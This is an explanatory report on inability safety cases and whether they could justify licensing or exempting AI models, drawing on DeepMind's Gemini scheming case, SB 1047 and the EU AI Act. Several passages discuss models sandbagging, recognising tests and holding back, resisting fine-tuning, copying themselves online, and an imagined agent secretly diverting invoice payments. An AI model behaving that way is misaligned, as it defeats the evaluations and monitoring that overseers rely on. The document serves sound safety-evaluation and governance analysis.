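# Inability safety cases as grounds for licensing or exempting AI systems

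## What an inability safety case is and what it could be used for

An inability safety case is an argument that an AI model is too weak to cause a particular serious harm, even if someone removed every safeguard around it. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its language model cannot help a novice attack a power grid. The developer gave the model a set of hacking exercises and trained it further to get the best performance it could, but the model still failed nearly all of them. The developer therefore asks to be excused from the duties that the law places on makers of powerful models, such as guarding the model's files against theft and reporting incidents. Whether the regulator should agree depends on what the failed exercises prove. It also depends on what the developer is asking for, because the law can reward such evidence in several ways, some much riskier than others.

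### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In the paper's sketch of a case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software tools, plus some further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.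 No set of tests could directly measure a probability of one in ten million, so the case depends heavily on the argument.

Safety cases come mainly from British industry. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates, and a standard condition of the licence is that the operator produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*). Aviation also uses safety cases, and the standard cautionary example comes from that industry. In 2006 leaking fuel met a hot pipe aboard an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14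 people on the aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) calls the loss a pure technical failure.

Safety engineers have complained that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that a traditional safety case covers a system from design to disposal. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests on the finished engine are one step among many. An inability case relies almost entirely on tests of the finished model, so the complaint applies to it directly. But developers discover a model's abilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*,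 so they have no design document that shows a model to be bad at hacking.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk. Similarly, the model could not plan an attack on the power grid whatever anyone did with it. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. The model could plan the attack, but the developer monitors its conversations and cuts off the dangerous ones. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free and able to steal but does not, like a model that knows how to attack the grid but reliably refuses to help. A deference argument relies on the word of the head of the security service that the diamond is safe. In the grid example, a second AI system with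 a proven record of sound judgment would vouch for the first.

Unlike the other arguments, an inability argument does not depend on safeguards. A control argument fails if someone copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which together make up the model) to a computer that the developer does not monitor, so Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition of every control argument. A trustworthiness argument is similarly fragile because anyone who has the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing. If the inability claim about the power grid is sound, stolen weights would not help a thief carry out that attack, and the developer could even publish them. Inability is therefore the natural argument for open-weight models, which anyone can copy, run and alter.

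Publication also makes the claim harder to establish. Outsiders can train a published model on new data or add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and breaks its work into steps. The argument has to cover what the model might be able to do after these changes. If someone later finds a better method, the developer can't withdraw the model as it could if it had kept the weights private. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a safety margin between the ability they measured and the ability that would be dangerous.

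The line between inability and control can blur in practice. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind argued that a model would need both to be as stealthy as the best humans and to understand its own situation well to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers liked the clarity of this claim, which avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are good.

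In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse the DeepMind case for an imaginary robotics company that wanted Gemini to write its code. The case did not transfer because it covered only Google's internal use and assumed the oversight that exists there. They therefore think it was arguably a control case all along. A customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it, and neither does someone who steals it.

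Barrett and colleagues think a genuine inability case would be very useful to such customers, but they doubt that developers can still make one for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Clymer and colleagues had already rated tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but thought the approach would extend poorly to more powerful systems, because a model that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. The realistic candidates are therefore smaller and older models, and perhaps stronger models that still lack a skill needed to cause the harm in question.

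### Measuring ability

A capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, a model can do a task. Testing a model on a working power grid would be irresponsible, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe to run and stand in for the harmful activity. For instance, to learn whether a model could break into a laboratory's servers, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving it relevant information and seeing whether it can spot the flaws in a login system. A model may do badly simply because it was prompted poorly. Evaluators therefore also use elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training.

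A model's score is judged against a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator treats the model as able to cause the harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety policies built around such thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. Under these policies, a model that reaches a threshold triggers stronger security and tighter controls on release. An inability claim is the claim that the model is below the threshold by a safety margin.

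Legislators have mostly preferred a numerical test, the compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models above 10^26. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and a regulator can check it without testing the model.

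But computation is only a proxy for ability. Some developers use a great deal of it to train models that turn out mediocre, and as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more of these models. While California's legislature was considering a bill with a 10^26 threshold, the blogger Zvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that he expected that much computation to cost less than $100 million within the year. An inability case would let a developer argue that a model over the threshold is not dangerous. It does not address models that fall below the threshold but are more dangerous than their computation suggests.

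### What the law could give in return

The developer in the power-grid example asked for an exemption, a release from some or all of the duties that would otherwise apply. California's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, included a "limited duty exemption" for models without hazardous capabilities.

A licence, unlike an exemption, is permission from an authority without which nobody may train or release the model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and models it on the US agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways must already approve a safety case before they grant a licence. Inability would be only one ground for licensing an AI model, since a capable model with convincing safeguards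 could also qualify. A licensed developer stays under supervision, whereas an exempt one might not.

The EU uses a rebuttable presumption, which means the law assumes something based on an easily checked fact and lets the affected party prove otherwise. A model over the EU's compute threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the Commission that, exceptionally, it does not. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure.

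The law could also grant lighter duties, dropping only those that the finding makes pointless. Clymer and colleagues suggest a rule of this kind, under which a model is likely safe if it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or if the developer secures its weights and monitors its actions on the developer's servers well enough. A law based on this rule would spare the developer of a weak model the costly security measures but could still require it to report incidents. This relies much less on the inability claim than a full exemption does, because some duties remain if the claim turns out to be false.

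### Who must show what, and what a mistake costs

For most consumer goods, the law applies mainly after the sale, when a product hurts someone and the maker has to pay or recall it. For more hazardous activities, it tends to require the operator to demonstrate safety first. In the British system, as Wilkinson describes it, the operator must show that it has identified the risks and reduced them as low as is reasonably practicable, and an independent regulator may prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends the same burden of proof for advanced AI, with developers proving safety in advance instead of the public discovering failures afterwards.

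An inability case fits this tradition in that the burden of proof is on the developer. Wilkinson explains that once a British regulator accepts a safety case, the document binds the operator, who commits an offence by running the installation in any other way. An inability case that wins an exemption instead frees the developer from duties, and it may also end the regulator's visibility into the model.

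Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators hear a "risk case" from independent experts alongside the developer's safety case, an idea they draw from Haddon-Cave's analysis of the Nimrod crash. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Having someone whose job is to look for attacks the developer missed matters more than whether their work is called a risk case. It matters most when a system is being considered for exemption, because perhaps nobody will examine it again afterwards.

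If a regulator wrongly refuses an exemption, the developer of a harmless model has to spend money unnecessarily, and its customers may wait longer for the product. The developer knows about the mistake and can reapply with better evidence. If the regulator wrongly grants an exemption, a dangerous model stays in use without the protections the law intended. Any harm falls on people who had no part in the application, and the mistake may stay hidden until that harm happens.

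Some invented figures show how lopsided this can be. Let C be the cost of the duties, H the harm they would prevent if the model proved dangerous, and p the chance that this harm would occur without them. On a plain comparison of expected costs, the exemption is worth granting only if p × H is less than C. If the duties cost $10 million, p has to be below 1 per cent for a harm of $1 billion, and below one in 10,000 for a harm of $100 billion. Many models would still pass. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a regulator would waste its time examining every model of that kind at length. The decision is harder for models that did poorly on the tests but not hopelessly.

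### Four views

There are four broad answers to the power-grid developer. The first is to grant the exemption, because duties meant for dangerous models do no good when applied to weak ones. The second is to grant permission for a limited period and require the developer to repeat the tests when the period ends or the model changes. The third, from sceptics of testing, is that capability tests cannot support a licence at all, because a model may fail through poor elicitation or may be underperforming on purpose. The fourth is to regulate the companies that build models, or how people use them, instead of regulating by what a model can do. The disagreement is about whether failing a test shows that a model cannot do the task, how long such a finding stays true as methods improve, and how exemptions for supposedly harmless things have worked out in older safety law.

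## How the argument is built, from a feared harm to a test score

An inability case has to show that a low score on a safe exercise means nobody could use the model to cause a disaster. Clymer and colleagues list six premises that connect the score to that conclusion. All six have to hold, so a regulator who doubts one has reason to doubt the conclusion, however badly the model did on the tests.

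### Six premises

The first premise is that a red team, a group of people who play attackers, has found the strategies that could lead to the harm. The team imagines the model without restrictions, as if its developer had published it. For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot for a detailed recipe for a biological weapon, or a model acting on its own might earn money online and keep copying itself until it had substantial resources. If the red team misses a strategy, nobody tests for it, and a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

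The red team must also design proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out these strategies. For the self-copying strategy, Clymer and colleagues suggest asking the model to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. This task is useful only if the strategy depends on something like it. A model that could not open the account might still earn money some other way, so its failure would be weak evidence that it could not carry out the strategy. A proxy task can also be harder than the strategy it stands in for, so a dangerous model may fail it. Tasks that are too easy are less of a problem, because they make harmless models look dangerous and the developer has every reason to point that out.

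The model then has to fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of the task done well. A few successes are enough to show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one is harder because a careful prompt sometimes improves performance a great deal. The red team therefore does the tasks itself, records how it did them and trains the model on the recordings. If the model then succeeds, the inability argument fails, because anyone with the weights could repeat the training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model that never happens to make a good attempt has nothing to learn from. Clymer and colleagues therefore give less weight to failure under this method.

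A fourth premise is that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the model has it. Fine-tuning might fail to do so because the model can do the task by a method that nobody demonstrated. The training may also go wrong technically, or the examples may be too few or too alike. A very advanced model might even resist the training on purpose. In all these cases, the low score results from the evaluators' technique rather than the model's limits. Clymer and colleagues admitted in 2024 that researchers did not have a good understanding of when the premise holds.

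A model that is incapable when tested must also stay incapable throughout the deployment window, the period for which the developer plans to run it. A model that keeps learning might work out the missing steps of a weapon from hundreds of conversations with biology professors, and users of an open-weight model can train it on whatever they like. The developer can respond by forecasting the model's abilities, for instance from the relation between training computation and ability, or by continuing to test the model after release. But further testing only helps if the developer can withdraw the model, which requires having kept the weights secure. The case then depends on a safeguard, although an inability argument is supposed to work without one.

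The last premise is that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real attackers, and as the model itself. Clymer and colleagues expect this to be difficult to defend. No red team thinks of everything, so the developer has to argue that the people it worries about would not do much better. To do that, it has to describe who they are, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. Attackers will also have scaffolding that did not exist when the red team did its work. New scaffolding can make an existing model considerably more capable, as chain-of-thought prompting did by having models write out their reasoning before answering.

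The safety margin is meant to allow for some of these errors. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the real task. For example, a model might find a flaw planted in a short program but fail to break into a small practice network, let alone a defended one. A large margin helps if the elicitation was a little weak or if scaffolding improves somewhat, but not if the red team overlooked a strategy, because the margin was then measured on tasks that don't test that strategy.

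### The power grid, worked through

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into a template for safety cases about hacking. It uses Claims Arguments Evidence notation, which safety engineers use to draw a case as a tree. The tree starts with a broad claim that nobody could check directly, and arguments break it into narrower claims until evidence can settle each one. One type of argument, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. Another, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. For example, a developer might replace "the model is bad at finding flaws in software" with "the model failed our test of finding flaws". Each step depends on an assumption, which the notation makes explicit as a side-claim. In this example, the side-claim is that the test resembles the real world.

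The power-grid developer's top-level objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave out a number, such as the one-in-ten-million target in Buhl and colleagues' earlier sketch, because they think it would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve. Their template also takes the acceptable level of risk as given, because setting it means weighing the benefits of AI, which can't be done by testing.

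The next step down divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and the inability argument covers only the conventional ones. The developer has no list of strategies to test for attacks of a kind nobody has seen, so it relies on watching for them after release, revising the case if they appear, and taking the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters here, which are reasons the claim might fail despite the evidence. Harm could happen faster than the monitoring can catch it, especially when other people are running copies of an open-weight model. The developer also has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its own product.

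A regulator that accepted the template and then exempted the developer from monitoring would remove part of the evidence it had just accepted. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take every copy offline, so the part of its safety case that covers novel attacks is weak from the start.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each made up of an actor, a method and a target. In Goemans and colleagues' example, the actor is a "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst with no security training) who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure, which includes the power grid. Their template ranks attackers in seven tiers, with a disgruntled worker who can't code at the bottom and a well-resourced state at the top. The technical non-expert is in the second tier,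 and the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience, is in the third. The developer claims that the AI model does not let the non-expert perform as well as an apprentice or anyone in a higher tier.

Developers have to test at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning those that need the least sophisticated abilities to cause harm. The idea is that an AI model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a difficult one. This saves a great deal of work, because developers can clear a weak model without simulating a state intelligence agency. But it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. A model might be useless to an amateur, who can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, and still save an expert weeks of reading code. Some attack methods are also secret for national security reasons, so a developer may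 not know the easiest route. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking the government's cybersecurity authorities.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to grade because the player either finds the string or doesn't. One set of challenges tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. A developer under pressure to release might choose challenges that its model is bad at, so the template lists this as a defeater and recommends having outsiders check the selection.

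A score means nothing until someone knows how people do on the same challenges. The developer therefore needs human baselines, which are the scores of people at each level of skill. Here are some invented results for a set of 50 challenges in finding flaws:

| Who attempted the challenges (invented figures) | Average solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Technical non-experts with web search | 4 |
| Technical non-experts with web search and the model | 7 |
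| The model as an agent, with hints from an evaluator | 9 |
| Cybersecurity apprentices with web search | 20 |

The threshold in this example is 20, the apprentices' average. The second row comes from a human uplift study, in which some participants get the model and others don't. The third row is for an agent, a program that lets the model work through the challenge itself, because a non-expert with some technical skill might do better by building one than by asking the model questions. Both results are well under 20, so the developer concludes that the model does not raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level at finding flaws. If the exploitation challenges give similar results, this risk model is not a concern. Once the developer has shown the same for its other risk models, the claim about conventional attacks holds.

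Nearly every step can be disputed. In the invented figures, the model raised the non-experts' score by 75%, from 4 to 7. Under the template this is not uplift, because an attacker has to reach a higher tier. But thousands of slightly better amateurs could do a lot of harm, and Goemans and colleagues list the number of attacks as a topic for future work. The apprentices' average may also hide a wide spread. If their scores ran from 8 to 31, the agent already did better than the weakest apprentice, and a cautious regulator might prefer a threshold of 8, which the model would exceed.

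Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that participants in human baseline studies may also be less persistent than real attackers. A student who spends a paid afternoon on the challenges may not try as hard as a criminal with several weeks. If so, the study will understate what attackers could do with the model's help. Goemans and colleagues say that a lack of reliable data from such studies makes an inability case less credible.

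The developer must also show that its tests drew out the model's full capability. Goemans and colleagues distinguish underelicitation, where the evaluators did not try hard enough, from sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose. The effort required depends on the attacker. Testing what a data analyst with $1,000 could do with the model may require only modest effort, while testing what a state could do requires the best prompts, tools and fine-tuning available. The evaluators should continue until the model has stopped making avoidable mistakes and more work brings little improvement. Even then, a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, and an evaluator without that collection can't reproduce the result.

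### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Unlike the hypothetical hacking template, Google DeepMind's scheming case concerns an actual model. A team led by Mary Phuong published it in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Here the attacker is the model itself. The top claim in their diagram is that the model, as deployed, could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad. The threats they considered were sabotage of code, research and the company's decisions.

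The argument makes two claims. The first is that a model would need both expert stealth and at least basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. The second, which is based on tests, is that Gemini lacks at least one of these. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind supports the stealth requirement by comparing the model to employees. Companies have generally managed to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them or taking them over, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as good as those people at avoiding notice.

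The second half holds if the model lacks either ability, which makes it easier to establish than if the model had to lack both. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the tests leave a 10 per cent chance that the model has the stealth and a 20 per cent chance that it has the awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. But Barrett and colleagues point out that both findings rest on the same method, proxy tasks, rather than on independent evaluations. A model that recognised the tests and held back could fool both sets. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance that the model has both abilities rises to 10 per cent, the same as from the stealth tests alone.

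For the stealth half of the testing, DeepMind compared the model with human participants on five tasks. The situational awareness tests examined whether a model would use knowledge of its own circumstances to remove a constraint on what it could do. DeepMind set a pass rate for these tests and made them public so that others could run them. It concluded that Gemini was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, and the model's official documentation cites the safety case. The human comparison had few participants, and their results were noisy. Barrett and colleagues note that the model did better than the humans on two of the five stealth tasks. They rate this as a moderate weakness. The small sample still makes it harder to claim that the model falls short of the best humans, since a handful of participants may not include anyone of that standard.

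DeepMind had already listed many of the defeaters itself, and *Lessons from External Review* marks which ones. Several concern the tests. The tasks may be too hard or too specific, and the stealth tasks are set in situations quite unlike code or research sabotage. Gemini may have done badly because of poor elicitation, because it recognised that it was being tested, or because it was sandbagging. Better scaffolding may also appear later.

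The other admitted defeaters are about whether a model needs such great stealth to cause severe harm. It might act too fast for human overseers, write code that no human could follow, or get more opportunities to cause harm than any employee has. Oversight of AI may also be weaker than oversight of staff, particularly if people have to review large volumes of model-written code, and a company may not want to pay for anything stricter. These defeaters seem the more serious, because better tests would not answer them. If a model can do severe harm with only mediocre stealth, showing that it lacks excellent stealth would not rule out that harm.

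### From test results to a probability

Neither the hacking template nor the DeepMind case ends in a number. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, looked at how one might get to one. They divide the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(disaster) = P(model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(disaster, if it schemes)

A developer making an inability argument tries to show that the first or the last factor is very small. The middle factor depends on the model's aims, which researchers do not know how to measure well, so a cautious developer sets that factor to one. DeepMind in effect does this when it claims that Gemini could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned".

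Balesni and colleagues describe four steps for estimating a dangerous ability. Evaluators first draw a graph of the abilities involved, with arrows showing which depend on which. They then choose tasks that measure each ability. Next, they run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do that task. Finally, they combine these into a probability that the model has the dangerous ability. Balesni and colleagues say that in practice evaluators do most of this implicitly, and seldom draw the graph or assign the probabilities.

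A test result doesn't translate directly into a probability. A model that fails a task 20 times out of 20 might still have a true success rate of 14 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. When every result is zero, Balesni and colleagues suggest breaking the task into smaller steps and estimating the chance of success at each. Phuong and others at DeepMind had tried a method of this kind in 2024, and it drew published criticism.

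Suppose an attack has three steps, and the model succeeds at them 50, 40 and 20 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented too.) If the steps are independent, a complete attempt succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. But someone with a private copy of the model may be able to fail and try again without consequence, and after 50 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87 per cent. The success rate per attempt is therefore different from the probability that the model can do the harm, and a safety case has to make clear which one it reports. The 4 per cent may be the relevant figure if a single failure would alert the victim, but not if the attacker can practise in private.

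This also assumes that the graph is complete and has tasks for every ability in it, that the tasks are realistic, and that the elicitation was good enough. These assumptions are close to Clymer and colleagues' premises, and no formula for combining scores can make up for a missing branch in the graph. Balesni and colleagues think that numbers produced by current methods would very likely be wrong. They recommend the formula mainly as a way to organise the reasoning, which seems right. A regulator would be mistaken to demand a probability and then treat it as a measurement.

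They also give an example of an inability case that fails. An imaginary AI company has an agent that prepares training data for other models, including one that copies invoices into spreadsheets. The worry is that the agent will secretly replace some payment details with those of an account it controls, so that the finished model sends customers' money there. The company first tries to show that the agent cannot scheme. It fine-tunes the underlying model on half of its scheming tests, then runs the other half. The model does well on most tests of scheming openly in its written reasoning, and it has some ability to disguise its scheming. Since nobody will read all of the agent's reasoning, the company can't rely on inability to scheme.

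The company then tries to show that the agent could not do the harm anyway. But the model triggers many of the sabotage tests, and when the company simulates the invoice attack and tells the agent to carry it out, the agent succeeds about half the time. The company therefore drops the inability argument and relies on monitoring and human review instead. The method is useful for licensing because it can show that an inability argument fails. A regulator could still license the agent based on the monitoring, but it would have no grounds for exempting the company from having to monitor.

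### Changes since 2024

The three 2024 papers remain the basis of the method, and later authors have mostly worked on how to record and handle doubts about a case, known as defeaters. Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as simply true or false, and left for later the question of which defeaters matter most. When Barrett and colleagues reused the DeepMind case in 2026, they kept a register of each defeater's status and severity. One defeater they rate as high is that tools, memory and accumulated context would give a deployed model stealth abilities that the tested model lacked. They also find that many defeaters would be fatal to a case resting only on inability, but matter less once the case relies mainly on control. For their own imaginary product, they see strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether. A developer seeking an exemption can't drop that argument, because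 the developer wants permission to do without the controls.

Safety engineers have also called for AI safety cases to follow the practices of older industries. Feakins and colleagues note that a safety case normally includes an assessment of how much confidence each part deserves. The 2024 papers mention the idea but do not develop it far.

Other changes have made the terms less clear. Lee and colleagues group inability with related arguments under "capability-limited" claims. One of their examples pairs the claim that a system could not cause serious harm, however anyone modified or used it, with the claim that its training makes it refuse forbidden requests. Clymer and colleagues would count the second as a trustworthiness argument. If a law exempted "capability-limited" models, a developer might apply with evidence that its model refuses to attack the power grid. The regulator would need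 to find out whether the model could do so once someone had trained it not to refuse.

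## The case for exempting weak models, in California's bill and Europe's AI Act

Lawmakers in California and the European Union have both written rules that release a developer from legal duties if it can show that its model is weak. California's rule was part of SB 1047, a 2024 bill. A committee removed the rule that June, and the governor vetoed the rest of the bill in September. The European rule, Article 52(2) of the AI Act, is in force. Both sets of lawmakers used training computation to identify dangerous models, and the exemption was a way to correct the mistakes this would cause.

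### The argument for an exemption

A compute threshold covers some models that are large but harmless. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that training computation is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model trained with ten times that amount, but only to transcribe speech, would not count as general-purpose because it can do nothing else. An exemption at the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies the same reasoning to a large general-purpose model that turned out to be bad at anything dangerous.

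Mistakes of this kind are likely to multiply. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and any time they spend on harmless models leaves less for dangerous ones.

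The duties also make less sense for a weak model. The California Legislature's June 2024 text of SB 1047 required developers to protect a model's weights, including from "advanced persistent threats" (skilled attackers with significant resources). It also required a way to shut the model down, a written safety protocol and a yearly certificate signed by a senior executive. If a thief could do nothing dangerous with the weights, protecting them this heavily mostly benefits the developer, which already has commercial reasons to guard them.

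The exemption could determine whether an open-weight developer released a model at all. Before releasing a non-exempt model, a developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from using the hazardous capabilities of the model, or of an altered copy, to cause a disaster. A developer that publishes its weights cannot control the copies, so its realistic option was to show that the model had no hazardous capabilities.

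Finally, the developer is in the best position to prove that a model is weak. It knows what data went into the model, can fine-tune the model to see what capabilities emerge, and can forecast results before training starts. A regulator would have to ask for all of this. An exemption also gives developers a reason to pay for good tests, and perhaps to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model passes them. But the developer also gains the most from a finding that the model is weak. California and the EU both responded by putting the burden of proof on the developer, but they differed on whether anyone should check the proof before the exemption took effect.

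### What California's developers would have had to show

The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) originally called the exemption a "positive safety determination". A developer could make this determination if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They also included the same amount of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other threats of comparable severity.

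The developer had to allow for a "reasonable margin for safety" and for how other people might later modify the model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out, or after someone gave the model tools or data, built it into other software, or removed its safeguards. A developer could not pass by showing that its model refused dangerous requests, so the determination was an inability argument as Clymer and colleagues define the term.

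But the April text set no limit on these modifications. With enough extra training, any model becomes a different and stronger one, and nobody could promise that this would never happen. The June text partly fixed this by no longer treating a model as a derivative of the first developer's if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the computation originally used to train it. If the original model was trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, other people could still add up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training within that limit, which is more than twice the EU's threshold.

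The California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over such a range. Its analysis, which concerned a similar limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, cited a leak that the committee thought roughly right, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The analysis compared this with OpenAI's statement that its models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times fewer. The comparison shows that a limit set as a fraction of the original training is far too generous to mark the point where a model's behaviour might change, but it doesn't show that so little fine-tuning could give a model a new dangerous ability.

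By June the California Legislature had renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and changed its standard of proof. The developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than reasonably exclude the possibility. The legislature also added a definition saying that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. This was closer to the high degree of confidence an auditor offers after proper checks, whereas the earlier wording was open to the objection that tests never exclude a possibility.

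The change made the exemption usable, but it left open how much doubt was acceptable. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent sure that its model cannot help cause $500 million of damage. If being wrong always led to that damage, the expected loss would be $25 million. The true figure would be lower, because an attacker also has to try and succeed, but it could still exceed the cost of complying with the duties. A developer and a regulator could disagree about whether 95 per cent was enough even if they accepted all the same test results.

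### Clearing a model before it exists

A developer could claim the exemption at two points. The later one came after training, when the developer ran the tests set out in its safety protocol. The protocol had to specify in advance which results would count as reasonable assurance, and to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If the model did badly enough, the developer sent a certificate with its methods and results to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The certificate was due within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after the model went into widespread use.

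At the earlier point, before training, there was no model to test, but the developer could argue by comparison with an existing one. The April text required the planned model to score lower than the existing model on all the relevant benchmarks and to have no greater general capability. The existing model had to either fall below the bill's threshold and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities, or already have the exemption. The June text used the wording "equal or lesser general capability". American makers of medical devices can similarly argue that a new device is like one already on the market.

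This would have spared most companies a lot of work, because only those at the frontier would have had to build a full inability case. The others could have cited the result. A smaller company would also have known whether its model was exempt before spending $100 million on training, the minimum cost for a model to be covered by the June text.

The comparison had a serious weakness because it concerned general capability, while the danger lay in particular skills. A model trained mostly on virology might do worse than an exempt chatbot at law, history and everyday programming, and so be less capable overall by most people's judgment, but be much more useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen. The exemption's definition would still have required assurance about hazardous capabilities, but the comparison, which was supposed to provide that assurance, would not have done so for this model.

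Errors could also build up, since each newly exempt model could serve as the standard for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that developers can measure general capability to within 2 points on a 100-point scale. Five models in a row could each pass as "equal" to the one before, and the fifth could be 10 points more capable than the model that someone tested. The bill also had no rule for what happened to the later models if the first exemption proved unfounded.

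### Certificates and mistakes

A developer could decide that its model qualified for a limited duty exemption without anyone's approval. It had to certify the basis for its decision under penalty of perjury, which makes a knowingly false statement a crime. The April text required this only for claims made before training, and the June text extended it to claims based on tests. The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certificates once a year and published summaries. The state's Attorney General could sue over violations, and a court could impose a civil penalty for a first violation of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, or about $10 million for a model that only just came under the bill.

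The threat of perjury strongly deters lying but only weakly deters poor testing, because a developer that sincerely believes in a bad test is not lying. The bill had a separate provision for developers that judged a model exempt in good faith before training and then found it stronger than expected. They counted as compliant if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they met the full duties.

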